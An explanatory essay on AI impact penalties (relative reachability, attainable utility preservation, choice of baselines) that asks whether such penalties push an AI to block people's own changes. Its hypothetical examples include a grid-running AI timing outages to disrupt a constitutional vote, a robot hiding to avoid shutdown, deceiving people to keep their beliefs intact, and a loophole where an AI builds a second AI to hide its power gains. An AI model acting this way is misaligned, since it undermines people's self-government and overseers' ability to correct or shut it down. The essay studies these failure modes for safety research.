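# Impact penalties for AI and human-led change: measuring the agent's own power or the state of the world

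## What an impact penalty is and why human change is a problem for it

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI's task reward in proportion to how much the AI's actions change either the state of the world or the AI's own ability to achieve goals. Researchers turned to such penalties because nobody can list everything an AI should leave alone while it works, and a general penalty for making changes might cover whatever the designer forgot. But people usually make changes too. They eat food, move furniture, pass laws, and sometimes replace their whole system of government. If those changes raise the AI's penalty, the AI has an incentive to prevent them.

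### What a stated goal leaves out

The usual illustration, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is a robot that has to carry a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over when the shortest route runs through it. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might instead short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and listing every such disruption in advance may not be feasible. A goal that covers only a small part of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the robot will cause heavy damage there for a tiny gain on its task. Amodei and colleagues also explained that a random change could in principle be an improvement but should be bad on average, because the present state of things may already reflect what people want. Much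 of the case for penalizing change depends on that assumption.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worried that a very powerful AI could do great harm while pursuing an innocent goal. It could filter spam from an account by shutting down the internet, or destroy a patient's cancer cells by killing her. A designer can keep adding safety clauses (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, don't reduce anyone's sense of liberty), but a more capable AI needs more of them. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed replacing the list with a general requirement that the AI have low impact. Such an AI would filter a few more messages or kill a few cancer cells and otherwise leave the world roughly as it was.

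Ordinary products have the same gap. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, gives a similar example in which a user asks the assistant to clean up the desktop and the assistant deletes all the files.

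*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward a designer would ideally write into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment, whatever the task is. Designers find the task part relatively easy because it is why they are building the system. The environment part has to cover everything else that could go wrong. Lindner and colleagues connect this to the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI research that arises because a description of an action has to state what stays the same as well as what changes. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for the environment part.

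### Reward minus a penalty

The formal proposals come mostly from reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns what behavior earns the most reward. At each time step the AI is in some *state*, a full description of the situation, including where the robot is, where the box is, and whether the vase is whole. The AI picks an *action*, the world moves to a new state, and the AI receives a numerical *reward*. A *discount factor* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At 0.95, a reward of 1 that arrives four steps from now is worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.815, now. The *value function* gives, for any state, the discounted reward the AI can expect to collect from then on if it acts as well as possible.

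The *no-op* is the action of doing nothing for one time step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as having the same effect as switching the AI off for that step. In a simulated grid, it is a fifth action alongside up, down, left and right. Doing nothing is harder to define outside the simulation. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is hardly passive.

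With an impact penalty, the AI's total reward at each step becomes

$$\text{task reward} - \beta \times \text{deviation from the baseline}$$

The *baseline* is the situation the designer compares the present one with. The *deviation measure* is the rule that turns the difference between them into a number. The weight β sets how much each unit of deviation subtracts from the task reward. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the AI needs a model for predicting what its actions will change, because without one it cannot make any comparison before acting.

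Krakovna and colleagues contrast the vase with an AI whose task is to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, but a sensible penalty should deter the AI from breaking the vase while letting it break the eggs. Whether it does both depends on the penalty's weight, β, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose the reward for reaching the far side of the room is 1, which is worth 0.815 by the direct four-step route and 0.735 by the six-step detour around the vase. If the penalties for breaking the vase add up to 0.2, the AI takes the detour, because the direct route gains it only about 0.08. If the penalty for breaking the eggs is also 0.2 and the omelette is worth 1, the AI breaks the eggs. Multiplying β by six raises the egg penalty to 1.2, so the AI doesn't make the omelette. Cutting β to a third of its original value lowers the vase penalty to about 0.07,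 so the AI breaks the vase. A hard rule against making the starting state unreachable would be worse still, because it would forbid the omelette however much it was worth.

The AI breaks the eggs only because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking them. The deviation measure does not take into account what anyone intended. It also does not take into account who made the change, unless the designer finds a way to include that.

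Armstrong and Levinstein also cap the task reward but not the penalty, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh unlimited impact. Even a well-aimed penalty has side effects. In the experiments in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do each other favors, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalizing the harmful favors cut the rate of harm in those cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the favor rate also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

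### A short history

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed side effects as one of five research problems, and their suggestions included a penalty on change, or a limited "budget" of impact. Armstrong and Levinstein had already discussed the idea in a manuscript dated 2015, although it reached most readers in 2017. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna credits that manuscript with first comparing the world to one in which the AI does nothing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a small test puzzle, modeled on the game Sokoban, in which a robot can push a box into a corner and never get it out. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes the AI for making states of the world harder to reach. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli presented attainable utility preservation (AUP) in *Conservative Agency* (2019). This method, developed between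 2018 and 2020, penalizes the AI for any change in how well it could pursue a set of other goals. Overman and Bayati have since applied an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026). OpenAI uses written rules instead of a numerical penalty. It instructs its assistant to keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones, and gives the example of an assistant that offers to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them.

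### When people replace their constitution

Suppose an AI runs a country's electricity grid. While it is running, the people elect a convention to draft a new constitution and vote to adopt it. The new constitution transfers half the presidency's powers to regional assemblies and abolishes a few ministries. Does the AI's impact penalty rise, even though the AI had no part in these changes?

An impact penalty can apply to changes that people make. The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the operators switched the AI on, with the old constitution in force. Against that baseline, every abolished ministry counts as a deviation, no matter who abolished it. Amodei and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that an AI penalized for distance from the initial state will resist change from any source, including the actions of others. The penalty also recurs at every time step for as long as the reform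 lasts, and people write constitutions to last. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent penalty of 0.01 per step adds up to 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, which equals the whole reward for crossing the room.

The AI can reduce that penalty by *interference*, which is action to stop a change that others or nature would have brought about. It gains from interference whenever the penalty it avoids is larger than the task reward it gives up. An AI that runs a power grid might give up almost no task reward by interfering. It could schedule maintenance outages for polling day in the districts that favor reform, or delay restoring power to the hall where the convention meets.

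Krakovna and colleagues built a simple version of this situation. A dish of sushi rides along a conveyor belt toward a hungry human, and the AI has to reach a goal square elsewhere, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt. An AI with no penalty behaves well here because it has nothing to gain from the sushi. When they added a penalty that compared the current state with the starting state, the AI pushed the dish off the belt, and the penalty was its only reason to do so.

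Naiff and Goel set the starting-state comparison aside because they judge such stagnation undesirable in the real world. An undated Alignment Forum reference page, *low impact*, gives the extreme case of a badly built measure that reaches its minimum when the AI freezes all matter in the universe in place. The constitution example also weakens the original argument for penalizing change, which is that if the status quo already suits people, an AI that preserves it helps them. People's decision to replace their constitution is fairly strong evidence that the status quo doesn't suit them.

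An impact penalty can instead compare the present with a world in which the AI did nothing. The convention meets in that world too, so the new constitution makes no difference to the penalty. If the penalty counts only the AI's own power, the reform matters only to the extent that it changes what the AI can do, for example by giving the regions control of the grid and revoking the AI's access.

### Three kinds of human change

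It also matters why people replaced the constitution, even if the text they adopt is the same word for word.

*Independent change* is change that people would have made anyway. The convention was on the calendar before the operators switched the AI on, and its delegates' plans have nothing to do with the grid. The penalty should not count this kind of change, and the AI should not interfere with it. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot assistant in a factory, which should not impede the workers. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna describes the remedy, which is to predict what would happen if the AI did nothing and attribute only the difference from that to the AI.

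A *human reaction* is a change people make because of something the AI did. Suppose the grid AI publishes accurate figures on power cuts, the figures show that poor districts get most of them, and the anger leads to a convention. If the AI had done nothing, the old constitution would still stand, so the comparison that excluded independent change from the AI's penalty includes this change. Yet the people read the figures and decided for themselves. Turner and colleagues chose a baseline that resets at every time step partly to allow for such responses.

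Armstrong and Levinstein give a smaller-scale example in which an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, which makes Alice win. They argue that this should not count as high impact, because many small things could have swung such a close election, and they look for a measure that counts only effects one could predict beforehand. Such a measure would exclude the effect of the breakfast, but it wouldn't obviously exclude the political effect of the power-cut figures, which a good forecaster might predict. On this approach, as an AI gets better at predicting people, more of their reactions count toward its impact.

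*Requested change* is change that people ask the AI to carry out, such as drafting the new constitution or redrawing the electoral districts it calls for. Because the change is the task, a penalty on it works against the people who asked for it. The *low impact* page has milder examples. If people ask an AI to paint all cars pink, they will notice that their cars are pink, and if they ask for a cure for cancer, death rates will fall. Nobody wants the AI to cancel these effects by obscuring people's vision or killing enough people to bring the death rate back up.

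A penalty can still give an AI a reason to undo what it achieved, which researchers call *offsetting*. Lindner and colleagues explain that the designer rewards the finished task but cannot assign a reward to each of its consequences, so the consequences earn zero. If the penalty still counts them as deviations, the AI gains by collecting its reward and then reversing them. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing a change long afterwards may do severe harm, because people will have made decisions that depend on it. For example, five years into a new constitution, judges will have ruled under it and regional governments will have borrowed money in reliance on it.

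Exempting every consequence of a finished task would be too permissive, since the pink paint might consist of self-replicating nanomachines. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Krakovna on this with the examples of a cancer cure and the internet, where much of the benefit comes from what people then do for themselves. Krakovna suggested resetting the baseline once the AI completes its task, but called that "a bit hacky" and said it was an open problem.

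## Choosing what to measure: the world's state or the AI's own power

A designer can base the deviation measure on the state of the world or on the AI's own power. A *world-state measure* depends on what the world is like, or on which states the AI can still reach. An *own-power measure* depends on how well the AI could achieve a range of goals, so a reform raises the measured deviation only by changing what the AI can do. This seems a good reason to measure power for anyone who wants people to stay free to change their society, though an AI can also do people a lot of harm without its own power changing much.

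### Distance between two descriptions of the world

Armstrong and Levinstein measure the world itself. The designer picks millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write X for the event that the AI comes on, ¬X for the event that it stays off, and V_w for the list of values that the variables take in a possible world w. The penalty is

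$$\max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

This is the largest difference that having the AI on makes to the probability of any one list. The hope is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. The variables don't need precise definitions. The stock exchange, for example, can be defined as whatever signal arrives along a particular wire, even in a world that has no stock exchange. But the designer must leave out any variable tied too closely to whether the AI is on, such as its electricity use.

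Taking the maximum can produce a small penalty even when the AI controls a lot, though. Suppose there are 20 variables, each of which would independently be high or low with equal probability if the AI were off. There are then about a million equally likely lists of values. If the AI fixes ten of the variables and leaves the other ten random, only 1,024 lists remain possible, each with a probability of about 0.001. The penalty is therefore about 0.001, even though the AI controls half the variables. It would have to fix all 20 to bring the penalty close to 1. Adding up the differences over all the lists and halving the total would give 0.999 when the AI fixes ten variables. Armstrong and Levinstein do allow for softer versions of the maximum.

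They also propose a measure based on utility functions, each of which gives a score to every way the world could go. With a large set U of utility functions and a large set F of facts, the penalty becomes

$$\max_{u' \in U,\; S \subset F} \left| \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid S, \neg X) \right|$$

The penalty stays low if learning that the AI is on makes little difference to the expected score under any function in the set, whatever else one knows. Ideally, the set would contain something close to everything people care about. This differs from a physical description of the world, but it still scores how the future will probably turn out, whereas AUP scores how well the AI could make it turn out.

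### What the AI can still reach

Krakovna and colleagues build their measures on *reachability*. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\,\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}$$

where π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), N is the number of steps that policy takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. A state the AI can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ_r below 1, states that take longer to reach score lower, and with γ_r at 1, the number of steps doesn't matter.

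The simplest measure of this kind is *unreachability*, which is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline from the present state. It hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the AI makes the baseline impossible to get back to, so an AI that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking ninety-nine others. Relative reachability deals with this by looking at every state instead of only the baseline. If s_t is the present state, s′_t the baseline and |S| the number of states, then

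$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

The penalty is the average loss in reachability over all states, with no credit for states that have become easier to reach. Suppose a room has three vases, each either whole or broken. If we ignore the robot's position, the room has eight states. With γ_r set to 1, breaking one vase puts four of those states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. The penalty grows with the damage, but each broken vase adds less than the one before. In a room of a hundred vases, the first would still add 0.5, and the other ninety-nine together would add just under 0.5.

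Relative reachability is a mixed case. Krakovna and colleagues define it over states of the world, but the reachability formula takes a maximum over the AI's policies, so the measure depends on which states *the AI* could bring about. People enter the measure only as part of the AI's environment.

This has odd results for a society. Suppose the new constitution revokes the AI's access to the grid and hands control to regional engineers. The engineers can still power any district they like, but the AI can't. Many states are now harder for the AI to reach, so the relative reachability measure rises. Suppose instead that the AI makes itself the only party able to amend the constitution. It can still bring about every constitution it could before, so the measure does not rise, even though the public can no longer change its own laws.

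### How well the AI could pursue other goals

An early measure of an AI's own power was *empowerment*, the most information that the AI's choice of actions could carry about its later observations. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing empowerment in 2016, but they noticed that an AI whose only choice is whether to cut off electricity to a million homes has just one bit of it. Turner and colleagues add that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the actions.

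For AUP, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. The *Q-value* of an action under one of these functions is the discounted reward the AI could collect if it took that action and then did as well as possible. Writing s for the present state, a for the action and ∅ for the no-op, Turner and colleagues define

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_i \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|, \qquad \text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

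The AI's total reward for the action is then

$$\text{task reward} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{PENALTY}}{\text{SCALE}}$$

The AI is penalized for the total change in its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, measured as a share of the ability it would have had after doing nothing. The weight λ plays the same role as β. In a made-up example, the AI that runs the power grid considers draining a reservoir through its turbines.

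| Auxiliary goal | Q-value of doing nothing | Q-value of draining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hospital lit | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the reservoir full | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| Charge the batteries | 6 | 7 | +1 |

PENALTY is 5 and SCALE is 24, so the ratio is about 0.21. With λ at 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, draining the reservoir lowers the AI's reward by 0.14.

Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty the same if the designer multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by ten, but not if a constant is added. If every Q-value in the table were 10 higher, the changes would be the same but SCALE would be 54, and the ratio would fall to 0.09. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, which cancels out the constant. In their test worlds, an AI with λ above 1 never finishes its job. Reaching the goal earns a reward of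 1 and ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero. PENALTY then equals SCALE, so the AI's net reward is 1 − λ, which is negative.

AUP reduces to relative reachability in a special case. In this case, the AI has one auxiliary reward function for each state, which gives a reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 otherwise, and the AI can't reach that state again later in the episode. Its highest expected total reward is then the discount factor raised to the number of steps needed to reach the state, which is the reachability of that state. Averaging the decreases in these values over all states, and ignoring increases, gives relative reachability. If the AI could stay in the state and keep collecting the reward, the values would go above 1 and the two measures would differ, so Turner and colleagues capped the values at 1 when they imitated relative reachability. Outside this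 special case, AUP can also cover goals with no single target state, such as making as many widgets as possible.

In practice the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues found that five were enough in a small grid. Turner told Filan in a 2021 AXRP interview that there was no formal explanation when the paper came out. The informal explanation is that abilities tend to rise and fall together. A robot that gets blown up can't do anything, and a robot that becomes faster can do most things better. If that holds generally, the average change in the AI's ability to achieve many random goals roughly measures the change in its power.

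Overman and Bayati rely on a similar idea, that an action with large effects on many auxiliary objectives probably has a large effect on the true one. But they replace the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions, so this kind of penalty doesn't have to measure the AI's power.

### Counting losses, gains or both

Krakovna and colleagues fit relative reachability and AUP into one general form:

$$\sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

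Here x ranges over target states or auxiliary goals, V_x is how well the AI could do at x, and w_x is a weight. The designer chooses the function f separately. A *decrease-only penalty* counts only losses relative to the baseline, so f(d) = max(d, 0). An *absolute penalty* also counts gains, so f(d) = |d|. Relative reachability was originally decrease-only and AUP was originally absolute, but a designer can combine either measure with either rule. In the reservoir example, a decrease-only penalty would leave out the gain for the batteries and come to 0.11 instead of 0.14.

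The decrease-only penalty is meant to protect options. It does not penalize an AI for repairing a bridge, which makes more places reachable, whereas an absolute penalty does.

The absolute penalty is meant to keep the AI under control. Turner and colleagues imagine a factory robot that expects its designers to shut it down. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal, so hiding in the factory increases its ability to pursue some auxiliary goals and reduces it for none. A decrease-only penalty therefore doesn't penalize hiding. An absolute penalty can penalize it heavily, provided the comparison extends far enough into the future to include the shutdown.

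This matters for the constitution too, because the freedom to change a society includes the freedom to get rid of its AI. If the convention votes to scrap the AI that runs the grid, a decrease-only penalty on the AI's abilities gives it no reason to let that happen.

### Penalizing the AI for getting better at its own task

In 2020 Turner proposed a version of AUP for very capable AIs that drops the auxiliary goals. He worried that a clever AI could hold its measured abilities steady while it gained power. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. The AI could build a machine that watches it and, if it ever starts pursuing that goal, limits it to its original chances of survival. Its measured ability to stay on would then remain the same, however much power it gained in the meantime.

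Turner's remedy was to measure the AI's ability to earn its own task reward R. If V*_R is the most discounted reward the AI could collect from a state, Q*_R is the corresponding Q-value, and s′ and s″ are the states that follow the action and the no-op, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s') \mid a] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'') \mid \varnothing],\, 0\big)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

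The numerator is the improvement in the AI's prospects compared with waiting one step. Neither losses nor immediate reward count. The denominator is what the AI gives up by waiting, and it keeps the penalty from fading as the AI becomes more powerful.

Other researchers were unconvinced. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that an AI can pursue a goal over time without becoming more able to achieve it. Turner compared the idea to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month without upgrading the machines. Shah then wondered whether repairing a broken machine or making the staff work longer hours would count as an upgrade.

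Krakovna's objection seems more damaging. An AI designing new viruses in a laboratory could accidentally let one escape and cause a pandemic that kills most people. This wouldn't make the AI any better at designing viruses, so the penalty would apply to reading biology textbooks but not to the pandemic.

Stuart Armstrong found another loophole. The AI could build a second AI that pursues the same goal and restrains the first one, so the first one's measured power hardly changes. Turner listed this among the remaining problems.

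### The argument that impact happens to agents

World-state measures also face a philosophical objection. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2019) starts from what makes people regard an event as a big deal. If something jumbled up stars that nobody can ever reach, the world's state would change enormously, but it wouldn't matter to anyone. Turner also predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel just as important to you whether or not you knew what anything is made of, so the feeling doesn't seem to depend on a detailed description of the world.

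Turner also appeals to the *ontological crisis*, in which a person's picture of what the world contains breaks down. For example, someone might read a physics textbook, conclude that only particles exist, and be unable to see how love could exist. If people judged impact by the state of the world under some fixed description, the crisis shouldn't affect their judgments. But Turner remembers being unsure what was a big deal during one such crisis, until it ended. Turner proposes that impact is a change in how well people can get what they want, so it happens to agents and only indirectly to the world. During the crisis, people are unsure what matters because they don't know what there is to want.

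The stars are a fair objection to a measure that counts all physical differences alike, but a weaker one to a measure that weights its variables sensibly. Ricardo Meneghin replied to Turner that any useful AI would have an internal picture of the world that leaves out trivia, such as the air it displaces by moving, and gives a lot of weight to humans. Measuring change in that picture would then need no extra work to set the weights. But Meneghin expects the AI to give humans weight because it might need to kill them to reach its goals, and whatever makes people an obstacle to an AI is probably not what they care about most. Turner answered that measuring reachable states by how much people care about them is just a roundabout version of the attainable-utility theory. If so, a well-weighted world-state measure could do the same job.

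John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, also pointed out that people's values concern things in their own picture of the world, some of which may not exist. If somebody wants ghosts to be happy, an AI might try to preserve that person's belief that the ghosts can be happy, and it could do so by deceiving them. Turner agreed, and added that such an AI might distract a person who was about to realize they were driving off a cliff, because the realization would lower their estimate of what they could achieve. Keeping the impact that people feel at zero is therefore a poor goal. People might feel a large impact from reading accurate figures on power cuts, but they would still be better off knowing them.

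### From people's abilities to the AI's

If Turner is right about people, an AI has an impact on them when it changes what *they* can achieve, but AUP measures what *the AI* can achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and a related method both protect the agent's own options. When a reader objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to measure its impact on people, Turner replied that the theory only described why people find things impactful and that the question of what to build was still to come. Getting from the theory to AUP takes a further premise, and Turner has offered two.

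Filan pointed out on AXRP that a broken vase is a loss to its owner more than to the robot. Turner answered that the robot's abilities are much easier to specify than a human's, since it is hard to say what a human's possible actions are. There is also a limit to how badly things can turn out for people if they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they really want. Turner admitted that this assumes the robot's ability to achieve a goal reflects the value to people, which isn't always so, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

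The guarantee makes most sense for a household robot with one owner. The citizens of a country disagree about the constitution and settle the disagreement by meeting and voting. If the AI interferes with the meetings and votes, the public will have a hard time deciding what it wants, even though the AI may still be able to carry out whatever the public wants.

Turner's second premise is a conjecture that AIs with the wrong goals would cause catastrophes mainly because gaining power helps them achieve those goals. If so, an AI with no incentive to gain power has little incentive to cause a catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that many researchers hold a related idea, that power is a *convergent instrumental goal*, one useful for achieving a wide variety of other goals. It describes resources, information and cognitive enhancement as ways of increasing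 an agent's power. Turner and others have tried to prove theorems along these lines, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what such theorems imply about the danger from AI.

But AUP needs catastrophes to come from seeking power, and even a perfect proof that capable AIs seek power wouldn't establish that. Krakovna's virus laboratory is a counterexample if it is at all realistic, because the AI there kills most people without gaining or seeking any power.

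The conjecture also concerns only catastrophes. The AI that schedules maintenance outages for polling day in the districts that favor reform barely changes its own power, so an own-power penalty gives it almost no reason to hold back. The penalty also gives it little reason to interfere, unless the reform threatens its access to the grid. But the task reward might give it a reason. If the AI earns reward for smooth demand, and a long election campaign makes demand fluctuate, it benefits from a shorter campaign, and the own-power penalty will do little to stop it from interfering.

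### Harm far from the AI

Own-power measures can also miss damage that happens far from the AI. Turner has conceded that if an AI broke vases on the other side of the planet, the loss would never show up in its attainable utilities. Discounting is part of the reason. The default discount factor in Turner and colleagues' experiments is 0.996 per step. If a vase is 2,000 steps away, a goal that gives a reward of 1 for picking it up has a discounted value of about 0.0003, so destroying the vase can't change the AI's ability to achieve that goal by more than about 0.0003.

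An AI can still do damage at such a distance. The grid AI might sell surplus electricity to a neighboring country, then cut off the supply on a cold night without affecting its options at home. The designer could add an auxiliary goal that directly rewards every hour the neighbor has electricity, and AUP would then register the harm. But the designer would then have to list distant things in advance, which an impact penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

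Turner's example of the inaccessible stars works because nobody can reach them, so nobody loses anything. The distant vase, however, has an owner who can reach it. An own-power measure leaves out both because the AI can't do much with either. For an AI that runs a power grid, a lot of what people value in their society is probably like the vase, since the AI has little use for things like village councils or language schools.

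The other measures do somewhat better. Relative reachability with a discount factor of 1 counts a distant loss in full if the AI could eventually have got there. Armstrong and Levinstein's variables are scattered around the world and beyond it, so a large enough disturbance should affect some of them wherever it happens. But large changes made by people affect them too, so the measure needs the right baseline to avoid penalizing the AI for those changes.

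### Stopping power-seeking or avoiding side effects

Turner's response to the distant vase is that impact measures are meant both to stop a highly capable AI from seeking power and to keep an AI from causing side effects. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), investigates both. For superhuman AI, Turner thinks that avoiding side effects is hopeless unless somebody first solves power-seeking, and that a clean solution to power-seeking wouldn't require the designer to explain to the AI what pigeons or cats are. Avoiding side effects completely would require such explanations, because some effects matter only because of what people value, and others are too far away to reduce the AI's options.

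By the time of the AXRP interview, Turner had become less hopeful about using impact measures on very powerful AI. Even if companies could set exactly how much impact to allow, competition would give each of them a reason to allow a little more, and Turner expected someone to allow too much.

Koen Holtman, an independent AI safety researcher, disagreed with Turner about how much the designer has to model. Holtman doubted that just tuning the constants in a formula for lost options could capture people's views on whether a mobile AI should drive over one human, some number of pigeons or some number of cats, if it had to choose. Holtman also thought that power-seeking mostly becomes catastrophic when at least two power-seeking parties whose goals are not fully aligned meet in the same environment, so a model of the problem needs at least two parties. For example, whoever controls an AI's future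 reward function has power over the AI, and indirectly over the AI's resources. To define that kind of control, Holtman had to extend the model beyond what the AI's own reward function contained. Turner replied that the simplest workable design would just keep the AI from gaining much power for itself.

Turner's design might be enough to prevent a takeover by the AI. For human-led change, Holtman seems closer to the truth. Suppose the grid AI gives the president's party, and nobody else, its forecasts of where the power will fail during the campaign. The AI is no more powerful than before, so a measure of its own power hardly changes, but the balance between the president and the reformers has shifted. To penalize the AI for that shift, a designer has to measure what each group of people can achieve.

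## Choosing the comparison point so that people's own changes are not charged

For both own-power and world-state measures, the baseline largely determines whether the AI is penalized for changes that people would have made without it. In small simulated worlds, a penalized AI took a person's food when researchers compared the present with the starting state, but not when they compared it with what would have happened if the AI had not acted. The results were the same for relative reachability and AUP.

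### Three baselines on one conveyor belt

The sushi test from Krakovna and colleagues shows how the baselines differ. The belt moves the dish one square after each of the AI's actions, and the AI can take the dish by stepping onto its square. Suppose the person at the end of the belt would eat the dish at step 4, but the AI takes it at step 2. The table shows where the dish is in the actual world and in each baseline.

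| Step | Actual world | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on the belt | at its starting place | on the belt | on the belt |
| 2 | off the belt | at its starting place | on the belt | on the belt |
| 3 | off the belt | at its starting place | on the belt | off the belt |
| 4 | off the belt | at its starting place | inside the person | off the belt |
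| 5 | off the belt | at its starting place | inside the person | off the belt |

The *starting-state baseline* is the fixed state of the world when the operators switched the AI on. If the AI leaves the dish alone, the person eats it at step 4. The AI can then no longer reach any state with sushi in it, so it incurs a penalty at every later step. If it takes the dish, it can still reach many of those states. Earlier safety methods used this baseline because their designers wanted an AI to be able to return to where it began, and it works well when only the AI changes anything. But Turner and colleagues point out that it can penalize an AI even for the movement of a clock's hands.

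The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the AI had done nothing from the start. The person eats the dish in that world too, so an AI that leaves the dish alone is not penalized for the meal. Krakovna and colleagues model inaction as taking the no-op at every step, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein compare with a world in which the AI was never switched on. Lindner and colleagues note that the two worlds can differ, because an AI may affect its surroundings just by being there. If citizens called a convention to get rid of an idle grid AI, the convention would exist in the no-op world but not in the world without the AI.

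The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be if the AI had done nothing instead of its last action. In this baseline, the dish is on the belt at step 2, so taking it counts as a deviation. From step 3 on, the dish is off the belt in the baseline too, so the AI receives no further penalty. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero. But nobody has gone hungry at step 2, so the designer usually adds an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what follows if the AI does nothing from that point on. It predicts that the person will eat if the AI leaves the dish and won't if the AI takes it.

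Turner and colleagues read each baseline as an assumption about what already serves people's goals. Using the starting state assumes that initial conditions do. Inaction assumes that the processes already under way do, and stepwise inaction assumes the same of processes that keep adjusting to what the AI does. For the country that replaces its constitution, the first assumption favors the old text, while the other two favor the elections and conventions that might replace it, which seems much closer to what a designer would want. Stepwise inaction remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it, partly because the starting-state baseline can penalize an AI for changes it didn't cause.

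### A definition of interference

At first Krakovna could explain interference only by pointing to examples like the sushi. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, supplied a definition. They start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the AI to do something else in the same place. So they give the AI an auxiliary reward for remaining able to do possible future tasks, each of which consists of reaching one goal state:

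$$\text{auxiliary reward} = \beta D \sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{n_i}\big]$$

Here β is the weight on future tasks, and F(i) is the probability that task i comes next. The discount factor is γ, and n_i is the number of steps the AI needs to reach the goal of task i, so nearer goals count for more. D is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise. Rewarding an AI for keeping its abilities is much the same as penalizing it for losing them.

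To test for interference, they set the task reward to zero and ask what the AI would do. Let W_π(s₀) be the total discounted auxiliary reward the AI expects from the starting state if it follows policy π, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as always doing nothing. The auxiliary reward creates an *interference incentive* if there is some other policy π_int for which

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

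In other words, if nobody has given the AI a task, it should have nothing to gain by deviating from the baseline policy.

Their simplest example has two states. In x₀ the dish is whole, say, and in x₁ the person has eaten it. Action *a* lets the world move from x₀ to x₁, action *b* keeps it in x₀, and nothing leads back from x₁. The baseline policy always takes *a*. From x₀ the AI can do a task that needs x₀ at once and a task that needs x₁ after one step. From x₁ it can only do the second. Leaving out the reward for the first moment, which is the same either way, the two policies earn

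$$\text{letting it happen: } \gamma\beta F(1) \qquad \text{blocking it: } \gamma\beta\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big)$$

The AI gets more for blocking the person whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). If γ is 0.99 and the two tasks are equally likely, it gets 0.495β for letting the person eat and 0.985β for blocking them. To remove the incentive by adjusting the probabilities, the designer would have to give the task that needs x₁ a probability of more than 99%.

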